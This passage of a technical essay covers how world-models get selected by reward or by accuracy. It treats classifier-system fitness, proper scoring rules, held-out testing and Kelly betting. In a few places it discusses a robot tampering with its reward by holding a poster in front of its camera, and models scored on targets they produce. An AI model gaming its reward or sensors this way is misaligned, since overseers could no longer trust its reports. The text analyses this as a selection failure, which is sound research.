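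### Strong overgeneral rules

An overgeneral rule applies in some situations where its action is correct and others where it is wrong. Suppose a robot comes to two junctions equally often. At the first, turning left is correct and has a payoff of 1000. At the second, the payoff is 0 for turning left and 300 for turning right. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a rule's strength be its average payoff, as in many later systems.

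| Rule | Payoff at first junction | Payoff at second junction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left at either junction | 1000 | 0 | 500 |
| Turn right at the second junction | Doesn't apply | 300 | 300 |

At the second junction, the overgeneral rule wins with a strength of 500 against 300, and the robot turns the wrong way. The overgeneral rule is also more likely to breed. The robot averages 500 per junction, but it would average 650 if the weaker rule controlled the second one. Selecting rules by payoff has reduced the payoff because the two strengths are averages over different places, and the overgeneral rule wins at the second junction with strength it earned at the first.

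Some systems choose between rules at random, with probability proportional to strength, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. They choose the overgeneral rule less often at the second junction, so its average payoff rises to 600, but they still choose it there two thirds of the time.

Holland had expected overgeneral rules to be useful. A general "default" rule would cover most cases, and more specific "exception" rules would outbid it wherever it was wrong, so it wouldn't lose strength through its mistakes. A more specific rule does bid more than a general one of equal strength, but their strengths don't stay equal. Every bid drifts towards the rule's average income, so the exception's bid in this example settles at 300 however specific the rule is. If the exception kept winning at the second junction, the default rule would earn 1000 every time it acted, and its bid would soon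 rise above 300.

Tim Kovacs, in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, calls strong overgeneral rules the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems and shows that they depend on the reward function. If wrong actions pay nothing, the overgeneral rule beats the correct one when

$$p\,r_1 > r_2,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the right action in the first and second situations, and $p$ is the share of the rule's uses that occur in the first. If every right action earns the same, this can't happen, because $p$ is less than 1. With unequal rewards it can, even if the difference is small. Rewards of 1000 and 900 are enough if more than 90% of the uses occur in the first situation.

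Rewarding every right action equally doesn't help much when the reward lies several steps away. In ZCS, a simplified classifier system that Stewart Wilson published in 1994, an artificial animal searches a grid for food worth 1000, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.71. The right move is worth 1000 at one step from the food, 710 at two steps, and 358 at four. Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, notes that all sequential tasks except trivial ones have strongly unequal values like these.

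Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, rebuilt Wilson's ZCS and reproduced its near-optimal performance in a small grid. When they lengthened the chain of actions needed to reach food, ZCS became less stable, and populations that had learned the task sometimes failed suddenly. They blamed both conflicts between overgeneral rules and the way ZCS created new rules. ZCS chose parents from the whole population in proportion to strength, so a rule with strength 1000 beside the food was almost three times as likely to breed as a rule with strength 358 further away. ZCS was also more likely to delete the weaker rule, even if it was the right one for its location. Cliff and Ross suggested basing fitness on accuracy.

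### Wilson's change of fitness

Wilson published XCS, a system that did this, in the same year. Its rules still predict payoff, and XCS still uses those predictions to choose actions. But the genetic algorithm favours rules whose predictions are accurate, whether the payoff they predict is high or low.

Each rule keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, $\varepsilon$. In the version of XCS now in common use, the rule's accuracy is 1 if $\varepsilon$ is below a tolerance $\varepsilon_0$, and otherwise

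$$\kappa = \alpha\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0}\right)^{-\nu}.$$

Typical settings are $\alpha = 0.1$, $\nu = 5$ and, for payoffs up to 1000, $\varepsilon_0 = 10$. A rule's fitness is based on its accuracy relative to the other rules that recommend the same action in the same situation.

| Rule | Predicted payoff | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left at either junction | 500 | 500 | 0.0000000003 |
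| Turn left at the first junction | 1000 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn left at the second junction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn right at the second junction | 300 | 0 | 1 |

The overgeneral rule predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time, so it almost never breeds. XCS forecasts the payoff of each action by averaging the matching rules' predictions, weighted by fitness. At the second junction the forecast is close to 0 for left and 300 for right, so the robot turns right.

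Without the third rule, the overgeneral rule would be the only one with a prediction for turning left at the second junction. A strength-based system would quickly delete the third rule because it earns nothing. XCS keeps it because it correctly predicts that the action earns nothing, and so XCS retains knowledge about actions the robot should avoid.

Wilson also had XCS breed rules within niches, which are groups of rules that apply to the same situation. A rule worth 300 at the second junction therefore no longer competes to breed with a rule worth 1000 at the first. Bull traces this idea to Lashon Booker's work in the 1980s, which also made rules with consistent payoffs more likely to breed. Breeding within niches also favours general rules, provided they are accurate, because a rule that applies to more situations gets more chances to breed.

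Wilson tested XCS on the six-bit multiplexer, a puzzle in which the first two bits select one of the other four as the answer. If the first two bits are 00 and the first of the other four is 1, the answer is 1 whatever the remaining three bits are, so one rule can cover eight of the 64 inputs. Sixteen such rules, half of them for wrong answers, are enough to predict the result of either answer to every input. XCS learned to answer almost perfectly and tended to find these rules. In a grid maze, it found nearly the shortest routes to food.

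The multiplexer result is weaker evidence for selecting rules by accuracy than it might seem. Bull reports that BOOLE, a strength-based system Wilson built in 1987, learned both the six-bit multiplexer and a harder eleven-bit version. When every right answer earns the same reward, the condition for strong overgeneral rules can't hold, and selecting rules by strength can work well.

### Was it the fitness measure?

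XCS differed from ZCS in more than its fitness measure, so its success doesn't show how much basing fitness on accuracy helped. XCS also bred rules within niches, which could have solved part of the problem by itself, since it stops rules near the food from crowding out rules elsewhere. Bull cites later work in which ZCS did better than in its early results and reached optimal performance on several standard problems, although it was very sensitive to some of its settings.

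Kovacs made a closer comparison between XCS and SB-XCS, which keeps as much of XCS as possible but uses strength as fitness. Strong overgeneral rules were fit in SB-XCS and unfit in XCS. This is the best evidence that the fitness measure itself matters, but Kovacs had to simplify the systems drastically to analyse them, so the results show which failures can occur, but not how often. Kovacs's earlier survey, *Strength or Accuracy?* (2000), concludes that accuracy appears to have several significant advantages.

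The problem of strong overgeneral rules also applies less to selecting whole world-models by reward. A selector that compared complete sets of rules would keep the correct set, because its average payoff would be 650, compared with 500 for the set with the overgeneral rule in control. Some researchers bred complete sets, starting with Stephen Smith in 1980. The problem applies more directly when a world-model has many parts and each part survives according to its own average payoff.

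Accuracy fitness doesn't protect against tampering, because XCS checks its predictions against the observed reward. Suppose the parcel robot received 8 for binning parcels and 10 for holding up the poster. Two rules that predicted these rewards would both have an error of zero, so XCS would keep both and choose the poster. Neither rule predicts what is in the bin, so inspecting the bin couldn't show that either is wrong. XCS learns to predict payoffs accurately, but it can leave out almost everything else about the world.

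Noise can also make XCS prefer a wrong rule. Kovacs constructed overgeneral rules that are fit in XCS by making the reward more variable in some situations than in others. For example, an action might give a reward of 0 or 1000 with equal probability at one junction and always 600 at another. A correct rule for the first junction predicts 500 and is off by 500 every time. A rule that covers both junctions predicts 550, which is the wrong average for each, but its errors average only 275 because the second junction is predictable. By the formula above, its accuracy is about 20 times as high. This fits with later work, cited by Bull, in which ZCS outperformed XCS on some noisy tasks.

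XCS makes this mistake because it compares errors from different junctions, much as selection by strength compared payoffs. Grading both rules only at the first junction would remove the wrong rule's advantage, but the rules would then tie, because XCS uses the average size of the error, which is 500 for both. Squaring the errors before averaging breaks the tie by giving the correct rule the lower error, 250,000 against 252,500.

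## Do proper scoring rules and held-out data select the accurate model?

XCS could favor a wrong rule because of how it measured errors. The choice of measure matters just as much for world-models. They forecast probabilities, but we can observe only whether the event happened.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the outcome arrives. An obvious candidate is the linear score, which is simply the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose the parcel robot's gripper picks up a parcel in 70% of attempts. A model that reports a probability $q$ of success scores $q$ when the gripper succeeds and $1-q$ when it fails, so its expected score is

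$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

The expected score rises with $q$, so the best report is 1. A selector using the linear score would therefore choose a model that assigns success a probability of 1 over one that assigns the true probability, which makes the linear score improper. Under a proper score, no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and under a strictly proper one, every other forecast does worse.

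Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how much harm an improper score can do. They used 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with five computer forecasts made 48 hours ahead. The average of the five forecasts had a typical error of 3.30 millibars, but their spread implied only 2.13, so a good probability forecast had to widen the spread. Gneiting and Raftery calculated which multiplier for the spread gave the best result under each score. The best multiplier was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.05 under the linear score, which is improper. Multiplying by 0.05 would have put almost all the probability on a narrow range of pressures that was usually wrong.

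### The log score and the Brier score

Let $q_i$ be the probability that a model gives to outcome $i$, so that its log score is $\ln q_i$ if $i$ occurs. If the true probabilities are $p_i$, the model's expected score is $\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, and a model that reports the true probabilities gets $\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. The expected loss from using $q$ instead of $p$ is the difference,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

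which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$. To prove that the log score is strictly proper, we need to show that this is positive unless the two forecasts are the same. For any positive $y$, $\ln y \le y - 1$, with equality only at $y = 1$. Summing over the outcomes that can occur,

$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i q_i - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

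Both sides are zero only if $q_i = p_i$ for every outcome.

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), he was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. For a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Reporting $q$ instead of $p$ raises the expected score by $(q-p)^2$, so the Brier score is also strictly proper. The table gives the expected scores when the true probability is 0.7.

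| Reported probability | Linear score (higher is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (true) | 0.58 | −0.611 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.765 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.30 |

The same forecast is best under both the log and Brier scores, but the two scores treat rare events very differently. Suppose one model's forecast for an even chance is slightly off, and another model predicts that the gripper crushes one parcel in a million when it really crushes one in a thousand.

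| Event | True probability | Model's probability | Expected loss, log score | Expected loss, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next parcel is heavy | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| The gripper crushes a parcel | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 | 0.000001 |

The two errors are about equally bad under the log score, but the error about heavy parcels is about 2,500 times worse than the other under the Brier score.

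*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses a mathematical result that helps explain this. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of simpler scores, each of which grades the decisions of someone who acts whenever the forecast is above a threshold $c$. That person loses $c$ by acting when the event doesn't happen and $1-c$ by failing to act when it does. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score gives threshold $c$ a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, which is about 250 times as large at 0.001 as at 0.5. A model that does better than another at every threshold also does better under every proper score. In the earlier betting example, selection by reward used only the threshold 0.5.

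The log score also has no lower limit. A model that gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that putting a floor under the score, for example by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, makes it improper. If an event's true probability is 0.0005, a model that reports 0 scores the same as one that reports 0.0005 when the event happens, because the floor applies to both forecasts, and slightly better when it doesn't. The gain is only about 0.0005 nats per forecast, but it favors giving zero probability to a real risk. The Brier score needs no floor. Engineers who prefer the log score can instead require every candidate to give each outcome a probability of at least 0.001, and score the forecasts unchanged.

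Even without a floor, a few extreme cases can dominate the log score. In the pressure study, selecting by the log score gave a spread of 2.41, the largest for any score. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this to records in which the five forecasts almost agreed, so that an ordinary error looked nearly impossible.

### Grading forecasts on new data

A strictly proper scoring rule gives the true probabilities the best average score over new outcomes, but on the data used to build a model, it gives the best score to whichever forecast most closely matches the record. A model that stored every past camera count and gave each one a probability of 1 would get a perfect log score of 0 on those counts, however badly it predicted tomorrow's. Engineers therefore hold back some observations until they grade the model.

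Held-out data don't help if the model produces the targets it is scored on predicting. Min and colleagues' collapsed model predicted its own encodings, which were nearly identical for every image, so it would probably have done just as well on new images. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same situations. This condition fails when each model's own policy determines what the robot sees.

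Holding data back leaves less for the model to learn from. The statistician Philip Dawid's prequential method, short for "predictive sequential", uses every observation for both purposes:

1. The model forecasts the next observation.
2. The observation arrives, and the selector scores the forecast.
3. The model learns from the observation and forecasts the one after it.

Cross-validation, a common alternative, repeatedly leaves out part of the data and fits the model to the rest, which may include later observations. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that the prequential method never uses later observations to predict earlier ones and predicts each outcome exactly once.

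*Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) explains Dawid's argument that a forecasting system should be judged only by how well it predicted what actually happened. The selector doesn't need to know how the model works or what it would have predicted in other circumstances. But this also means that if a model is wrong about posters, the error doesn't affect its score until somebody holds up a poster.

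Under this method, a model scores lower when it has to learn a success rate while predicting. Suppose a model starts out treating every success rate for the gripper as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, it gives the next success a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$. If the gripper succeeds twice, fails once and succeeds again, the model gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, which multiply to 1/20, for a total log score of −3.00. A success rate of 0.75, fitted after all four attempts, would score −2.25, but only because it used the outcomes it was supposed to predict. The model scores 0.75 nats lower because it had to learn the rate as the attempts came in.

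The 1/20 is also the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the whole record before seeing any of it. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) derives this from the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities:

$$\ln P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}, M).$$

The difference between two models' total log scores is therefore the logarithm of their Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds of one model against the other. Gneiting and Raftery note that this holds for forecasting rules of any kind. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes an agent that learns video games by weighing candidate programs for a game's rules this way, and points out that only the differences in likelihood between candidates matter.

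Total log scores also measure description length. A well-designed code can store an event of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the model with the best total gives the shortest description of the record. A common shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), subtracts $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$ from the score of the best fit, for a model with $d$ adjustable numbers and $n$ observations. For the gripper, BIC subtracts $\frac{1}{2}\ln 4 = 0.69$ nats, close to the actual penalty of 0.75.

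Selectors can also score each forecast in turn with other proper scoring rules and add up the scores. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) argues that, as the data grow, the model with the best total should typically be the true one, if the true model is among the candidates.

### Twenty readings of a scale

Suppose engineers put a weighing scale under the parcel robot's bin that reports "full" or "not full". They withhold 20 of its readings from both the true model and the deluded one. The poster is in front of the camera for 5 of these readings. The deluded model predicts "full" for all 5, but the scale reports "not full" each time.

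| World-model | Probability given to each of the 15 ordinary readings | Probability given to each of the 5 poster readings | Total log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0.9 | −2.11 | 0.01 |
| Deluded | 0.9 | 0.05 | −16.56 | 0.23 |

Each poster reading multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by $0.9/0.05 = 18$, so five of them multiply the odds by $18^5$, or about 1.9 million. A selector who initially thought the deluded model a thousand times as likely as the true one would now favour the true one by about 1,900 to one. If one of the five readings had been "full", the five together would still have multiplied the odds by about 11,000.

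The multiplication assumes that each reading is new evidence. If the scale stuck after the first poster reading and repeated it four times, the evidence is closer to 18 to 1.

Each ordinary reading multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.9 = 1$, so without the poster readings the two models tie, however many ordinary readings there are.

A selector can use the scale to grade what the robot believes about the bin instead of what it expects its camera to report. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of test, in which the selector applies the Brier and log scores to an agent's probabilities for the hidden state of the world, separately from its actions. Someone has to find out the true state, and they can rely on the scale for this only if the robot can't tamper with it too.

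### Situations missing from the test

If the poster is up 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen readings will include it. A 95% chance of including it at least once takes 299 readings. Engineers need far fewer if they put up the poster themselves.

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) designed tests on this principle in *One Life to Learn*. Their system, OneLife, learns the rules of a survival game from a single run. A language model proposes many small rules as programs, and the system adjusts the rules' weights to maximise the log-likelihood of what happened, which pushes the weights of wrong rules towards zero. Since random play might never include rare or important events, Khan and colleagues scripted scenarios that covered every achievement in the game, from collecting wood to making an iron sword. In each test, the learned model had to pick the real next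 state from 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which broke the game's rules.

| Method | Picked the real next state | Changes needed to turn the predicted state into the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| Weights from an earlier method, PoE-World | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| The same rules without fitted weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife, weights fitted by log-likelihood | 18.7% | 8.8 |

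Fitting the weights by log-likelihood helped the model recognise what could happen next, although it was still wrong four times out of five. The last column alone would not have shown this improvement. Most of the game stays the same from one step to the next, so a model can need few corrections just by predicting little change.

A model's average score can also improve while its predictions get worse in some situations. *WorldLLM* (2025) reports that giving a language model written hypotheses about the rules of a text game raised the likelihood of the observed next states. With one version of the method, the share of real next states among the model's top three predictions rose from 0% to 40% for growing a plant but fell from 100% to 71% for holding a single object, with large differences between runs. Anyone who needs a model to be accurate in particular situations should therefore check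 its score in each of them.

Deliberate testing is most efficient when it targets the points where the candidate models disagree. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that weights candidate models by their marginal likelihood, often approximated by BIC, and then chooses the experiment whose result should best distinguish them. For the parcel robot, such a system would take a scale reading with the poster up, because the true and deluded models make the same predictions about everything else. But this method can't find a mistake that all the candidates share.

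Proper scores are least informative about the most extreme events. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, under weak conditions, for any forecast of a quantity there is another with almost the same expected score but very different predictions about extreme values. A robot's model could predict ordinary forces on its gripper almost perfectly and be badly wrong about the rare forces that break the gripper.

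### No true model among the candidates

In the betting example, where the true chance of winning was 0.55, the 0.49 model's expected log score is better than the 0.95 model's by 0.681 nats per round. After 20 rounds with the expected 11 wins, the Bayes factor would favor the 0.49 model by about 800,000 to one, although that model is false and leads the agent to decline a profitable bet. A huge Bayes factor shows only that one model predicted much better than the other.

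Proper scores can also differ in how they rank false models. The log score ranks the model that was wrong about heavy parcels above the one that was wrong about crushed parcels, and the Brier score reverses the order. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such differences persist even with unlimited data, so a selector has to choose a score that suits the purpose.

Combining models may work better than choosing one. *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* (Clarke, 2003) compares two ways to combine them. Bayesian averaging weights each model by its probability given the data. Stacking uses a technique similar to cross-validation to choose weights based on how well the combination predicts left-out data. Clarke simulated three candidate models, each with its own three explanatory variables, and measured the squared error of the combined model's coefficients from 100 observations.

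| What the true model contains | Bayesian averaging | Stacking | Most probable single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one candidate's variables | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| Variables from all three candidates | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Variables from two candidates, plus a new one | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Variables from one candidate, plus two new ones | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Bayesian averaging did best when the true model was a candidate, while stacking did best when the truth combined parts of several candidates, because its weights don't depend on any one candidate being right. Neither could add variables that every candidate lacked, and all three methods did badly when two such variables were missing.

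*Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei, 2025) makes each model's weight depend on the situation, which improved accuracy on tasks such as detecting credit-card fraud. If the parcel robot's data included enough poster readings, this method could give the deluded model weight in forecasts about ordinary work but not in forecasts about posters.

Murphy's system adds new candidates instead. It checks the leading model against new data and, if the error is too large, prompts a language model for more candidates. In one simulated chemical reaction, no candidate fitted well after 6 or 15 measurements. The second round of proposals included an equation that sharply reduced the error. Murphy tested the system on reactions, virtual diabetes patients and simulated neurons, and it generally predicted the results of new experiments better than other methods did with the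 same amount of data.

It sometimes chose the wrong form of equation, though. For one reaction, its error after 15 measurements was 0.115, above the pass mark of 0.05, while a rival method's was 0.018. The main tests also measure only the squared error of the average prediction. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because a model with the wrong probabilities can still get the best expected score if its average is right. Murphy's system selects models by a score that rewards correct probabilities, but the main results don't show how accurate the selected models' probabilities are.

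### Accuracy about irrelevant details

The log score adds up errors about everything in the record. Suppose the record also includes 20 camera images of 10,000 pixels each, and the deluded model scores 0.001 nats better on each pixel, perhaps because it has a better model of the corridor lights. It then gains 200 nats on the images, far more than the 14.45 nats it lost on the scale readings. A selector who used the whole record would keep the deluded model.

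Lee and colleagues' program logs had the same problem, with ten irrelevant entries and one that mattered. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* recommends separately grading a model's predictions about the task, the dynamics and the reward, and checking whether those grades match the performance of agents trained in the model.

The simplest solution for the parcel robot is to score only the scale readings. This score is strictly proper for the contents of the bin and leaves out the lights. The selector can instead give some situations more weight, for instance by counting every poster reading ten times. This is safe as long as the weight depends only on information available to the selector before the outcome, because the true probabilities still get the best expected score in every situation.

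Weighting the outcomes themselves isn't safe. Suppose the gripper crushes fragile parcels 10% of the time, and the selector multiplies the log score by 9 whenever that happens. A model that reports $q$ has an expected score of

$$9 \times 0.1 \ln q + 0.9 \ln(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 0.5$. The extra weight rewards the model for exaggerating the danger fivefold.

A selector can emphasise important outcomes and still use a proper score. For a forecast of how many parcels are in the bin, it can calculate a Brier score for each of the events "at least one parcel", "at least two parcels" and so on, and give more weight to the thresholds that matter. Each Brier score is proper, so the weighted sum is too. This is a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend as less sensitive to extreme cases than the log score. Unlike the log score, it also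 rewards forecasts for being close. If the bin holds 8 parcels, a model that predicted 7 scores better than one that predicted 2.

*Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) adds a decision loss to the score. Raeth and Ludwig point out that training on a strictly proper score concentrates on the most common data, and a model with limited capacity may neglect rare events that cause large losses. The added term is the loss from taking the action that looks best under the forecast. It is a proper score because nobody can lower its expected value by reporting false probabilities. It is not strictly proper, because different forecasts can lead to the same action, but adding it to a strictly proper score gives a strictly proper total.

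In a simulation, the outcome fell into one of two clusters, and the more expensive cluster had a true probability of 0.4. A model trained only on the strictly proper score gave that cluster too little probability, and adding the decision cost brought the estimate closer to 0.4. Training on the decision cost alone still led to good decisions but badly distorted the rest of the forecast, which shows why the strictly proper score is necessary. However, the method requires a known cost function, and a model tuned to one set of costs may have used its capacity in the wrong places for another.

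### Using one held-out set too often

Every comparison on a held-out set gives a model another chance to win by luck. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, as Brier scores for yes-or-no events do, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the results can be. For one model and $n$ independent data points, the probability that the average loss is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $N$ models, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most $N$ times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ with 1,000 models and 1,000 points gives

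$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40{,}000}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.073.$$

With 95% confidence, every one of the 1,000 estimates is therefore within about 0.07 of the true value. The model with the lowest estimated loss is then at most about 0.15 worse than the best candidate. The margin for each estimate would be 0.043 with a single model and 0.094 with a million, so it grows slowly as more models are tried.

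Log-score losses have no upper limit, so this bound doesn't apply to them directly. If every candidate gives each outcome a probability of at least 0.001, losses can't exceed 6.9 nats, but the margin for 1,000 models grows to about 0.5 nats.

The bound also assumes that the engineers fixed all the models before looking at the held-out results. The bound can fail badly if they use those results to build the next model. Suppose the held-out outcomes are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and 1,000 models guess them at random. An engineer reverses the guesses of every model that was right less than half the time, then builds a new model that takes the majority vote of all 1,000. On average, the new model gets about 79% of the held-out tosses right, because the engineer used those tosses to decide which guesses to reverse. On new tosses it is right half the time, so the held-out estimate of its error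 rate is too low by about 0.29, roughly four times the margin for 1,000 fixed models.

Few engineers would do this on purpose, but they can get a similar effect by repeatedly adjusting a world-model and keeping whatever improves its held-out score. Prequential grading avoids the problem if engineers score each new model only on outcomes that arrived after they finished building it. They can also keep a second held-out set and use it once, to score only the winning model. With 1,000 fresh points, the margin for the winner's score is again 0.043.

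## Can reward be made to select for accuracy?

Engineers can select models by how well they predict held-out data instead of by reward. If they want to keep selecting by reward, they can change what they reward so that the model with the best forecasts gets the most reward.

### Every decision grades a forecast

Suppose a robot looks after parcels in an open yard and decides each morning whether to cover them. The chance of rain is 0.7, and nothing the robot does affects the weather. Covering the parcels on a dry day reduces its reward by $c$, and leaving them uncovered on a wet day reduces it by $1-c$. The robot should therefore cover them if the chance of rain is above $c$.

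Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that almost any decision of this kind yields a proper scoring rule. Let $L(x,a)$ be the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $x$, and let $a_Q$ be the action that looks best under forecast $Q$. The score of a forecast is the loss from acting on it, like the decision loss that Raeth and Ludwig added to their training score:

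$$S(x,Q) = L(x, a_Q).$$

Applied to a single decision, the no-advantage result implies that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Grünwald and Dawid assume that "Nature takes no account of the action chosen", which is true of rain.

The score is usually not strictly proper, so a false forecast can score the same as the true one. The table gives the expected loss from three forecasts of rain.

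| Forecast | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.8$ | Average over all $c$ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.150 |
| 0.7 (true) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.125 |

At $c = 0.3$, all three forecasts lead the robot to cover the parcels, so they earn the same reward. The forecast of 0.4 earns less than the true one only when $c$ is between 0.4 and 0.7, and the forecast of 0.9 only when $c$ is between 0.7 and 0.9. If the robot faces the whole range of $c$, perhaps because some days' parcels are fragile and others are waterproof, the true forecast earns more than either of the others.

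For a forecast $q$ and a true probability $p$, the average in the last column is

$$\int_0^q c\,(1-p)\,dc + \int_q^1 (1-c)\,p\,dc = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-p)\,q^2 + p\,(1-q)^2\right],$$

which is half the expected Brier score. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that one method of comparing forecasters covers both every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions. A weighted average over thresholds is strictly proper if every range of them, however narrow, carries some weight. If $c$ never rose above 0.5, the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 would always tie.

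A real agent faces only so many thresholds and sometimes chooses badly. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, works out how much its choices then reveal. The agent chooses between a bet on some event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats the choice for $K$ evenly spaced lotteries. The share of lotteries that it turns down in favour of the event is an estimate of the probability it acts on. The average squared error of this estimate, compared with the true probability, is at most

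$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it gives up. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. With one lottery it could be as large as 0.5, because the choice shows only which side of one half the probability is on. Nayebi also constructs two small environments in which the best even-odds bet is the same for every event, although the probabilities differ.

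Regret matters more than the number of lotteries. If the agent falls just 1% short of the maximum success rate, the bound for ten lotteries rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Choosing the wrong side of a close bet barely lowers the success rate, so an agent can get close to the maximum with noticeably wrong probabilities.

### Betting a share of one's wealth

A payoff can also depend on the exact forecast if the agent decides how much to stake. Suppose one kind of ticket pays 1 if the parcel robot's gripper picks up the next parcel, and another pays 1 if it doesn't. Each bettor spends their whole wealth every round, dividing it between the two kinds in proportion to the probability they give each outcome. They are called Kelly bettors, after John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that betting this way makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

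If a success ticket costs $m$, a bettor with wealth $w$ who gives success a probability of $q$ buys $qw/m$ of them. After the round, the bettor has

$$\frac{q}{m}\,w \ \text{ after a success, or } \ \frac{1-q}{1-m}\,w \ \text{ after a failure.}$$

The price that balances the market is the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) points out that the formulas for this price and for each bettor's wealth after the round are those of Bayes' rule. If we treat each bettor's share of the wealth before the round as the prior probability that the bettor is right, the share after the round is the posterior probability.

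Suppose the gripper succeeds 70% of the time, and two bettors have equal wealth. One believes the probability of success is 0.7, and the other believes it is 0.5. The first price is 0.6.

| | Bettor at 0.7 | Bettor at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Share if the first attempt succeeds | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Share if the first attempt fails | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Each success multiplies the ratio of their wealth by $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$, and each failure multiplies it by $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows each round by

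$$0.7 \ln 1.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.6 \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

After 100 rounds with the expected 70 successes, the accurate bettor is about 3,700 times as rich as the other. But the number of successes can vary, and the bettor at 0.5 has about a 2% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds.

The 0.082 nats is also the gap between the two forecasts' expected log scores. If bettors start with equal wealth, the richest therefore has the best total log score, and selecting by reward is the same as selecting by accuracy.

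This depends on reinvesting the winnings. At a price of 0.6, a bettor who believes the probability of success is 0.7 expects to gain about 4% in the first round by splitting the stake, but about 17% by putting everything on success. Like the linear score, selecting only on average winnings from single rounds would favour a bettor who exaggerates and puts everything on success. But over many rounds, one failure wipes that bettor out, and the chance of surviving ten rounds is under 3%.

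Letting the agent choose its stake can also reverse an earlier result. When an agent could only accept or decline a bet with a true winning chance of 0.55, the 0.95 model earned more than the 0.49 model. If two Kelly bettors used these models, the one at 0.49 would gain on the other by 0.681 nats per round, because the payoff now depends on the probability itself and not only on which side of a threshold it falls.

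### Do markets make accurate people rich?

Real traders don't all stake their wealth like this, and they spend some of it. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that whether a market still favours accurate beliefs depends on whether it is complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event. In a complete market whose total resources stay within fixed limits, who keeps any wealth in the long run depends only on traders' beliefs and patience, not on their appetite for risk. Among equally patient traders, the market favours those with accurate beliefs.

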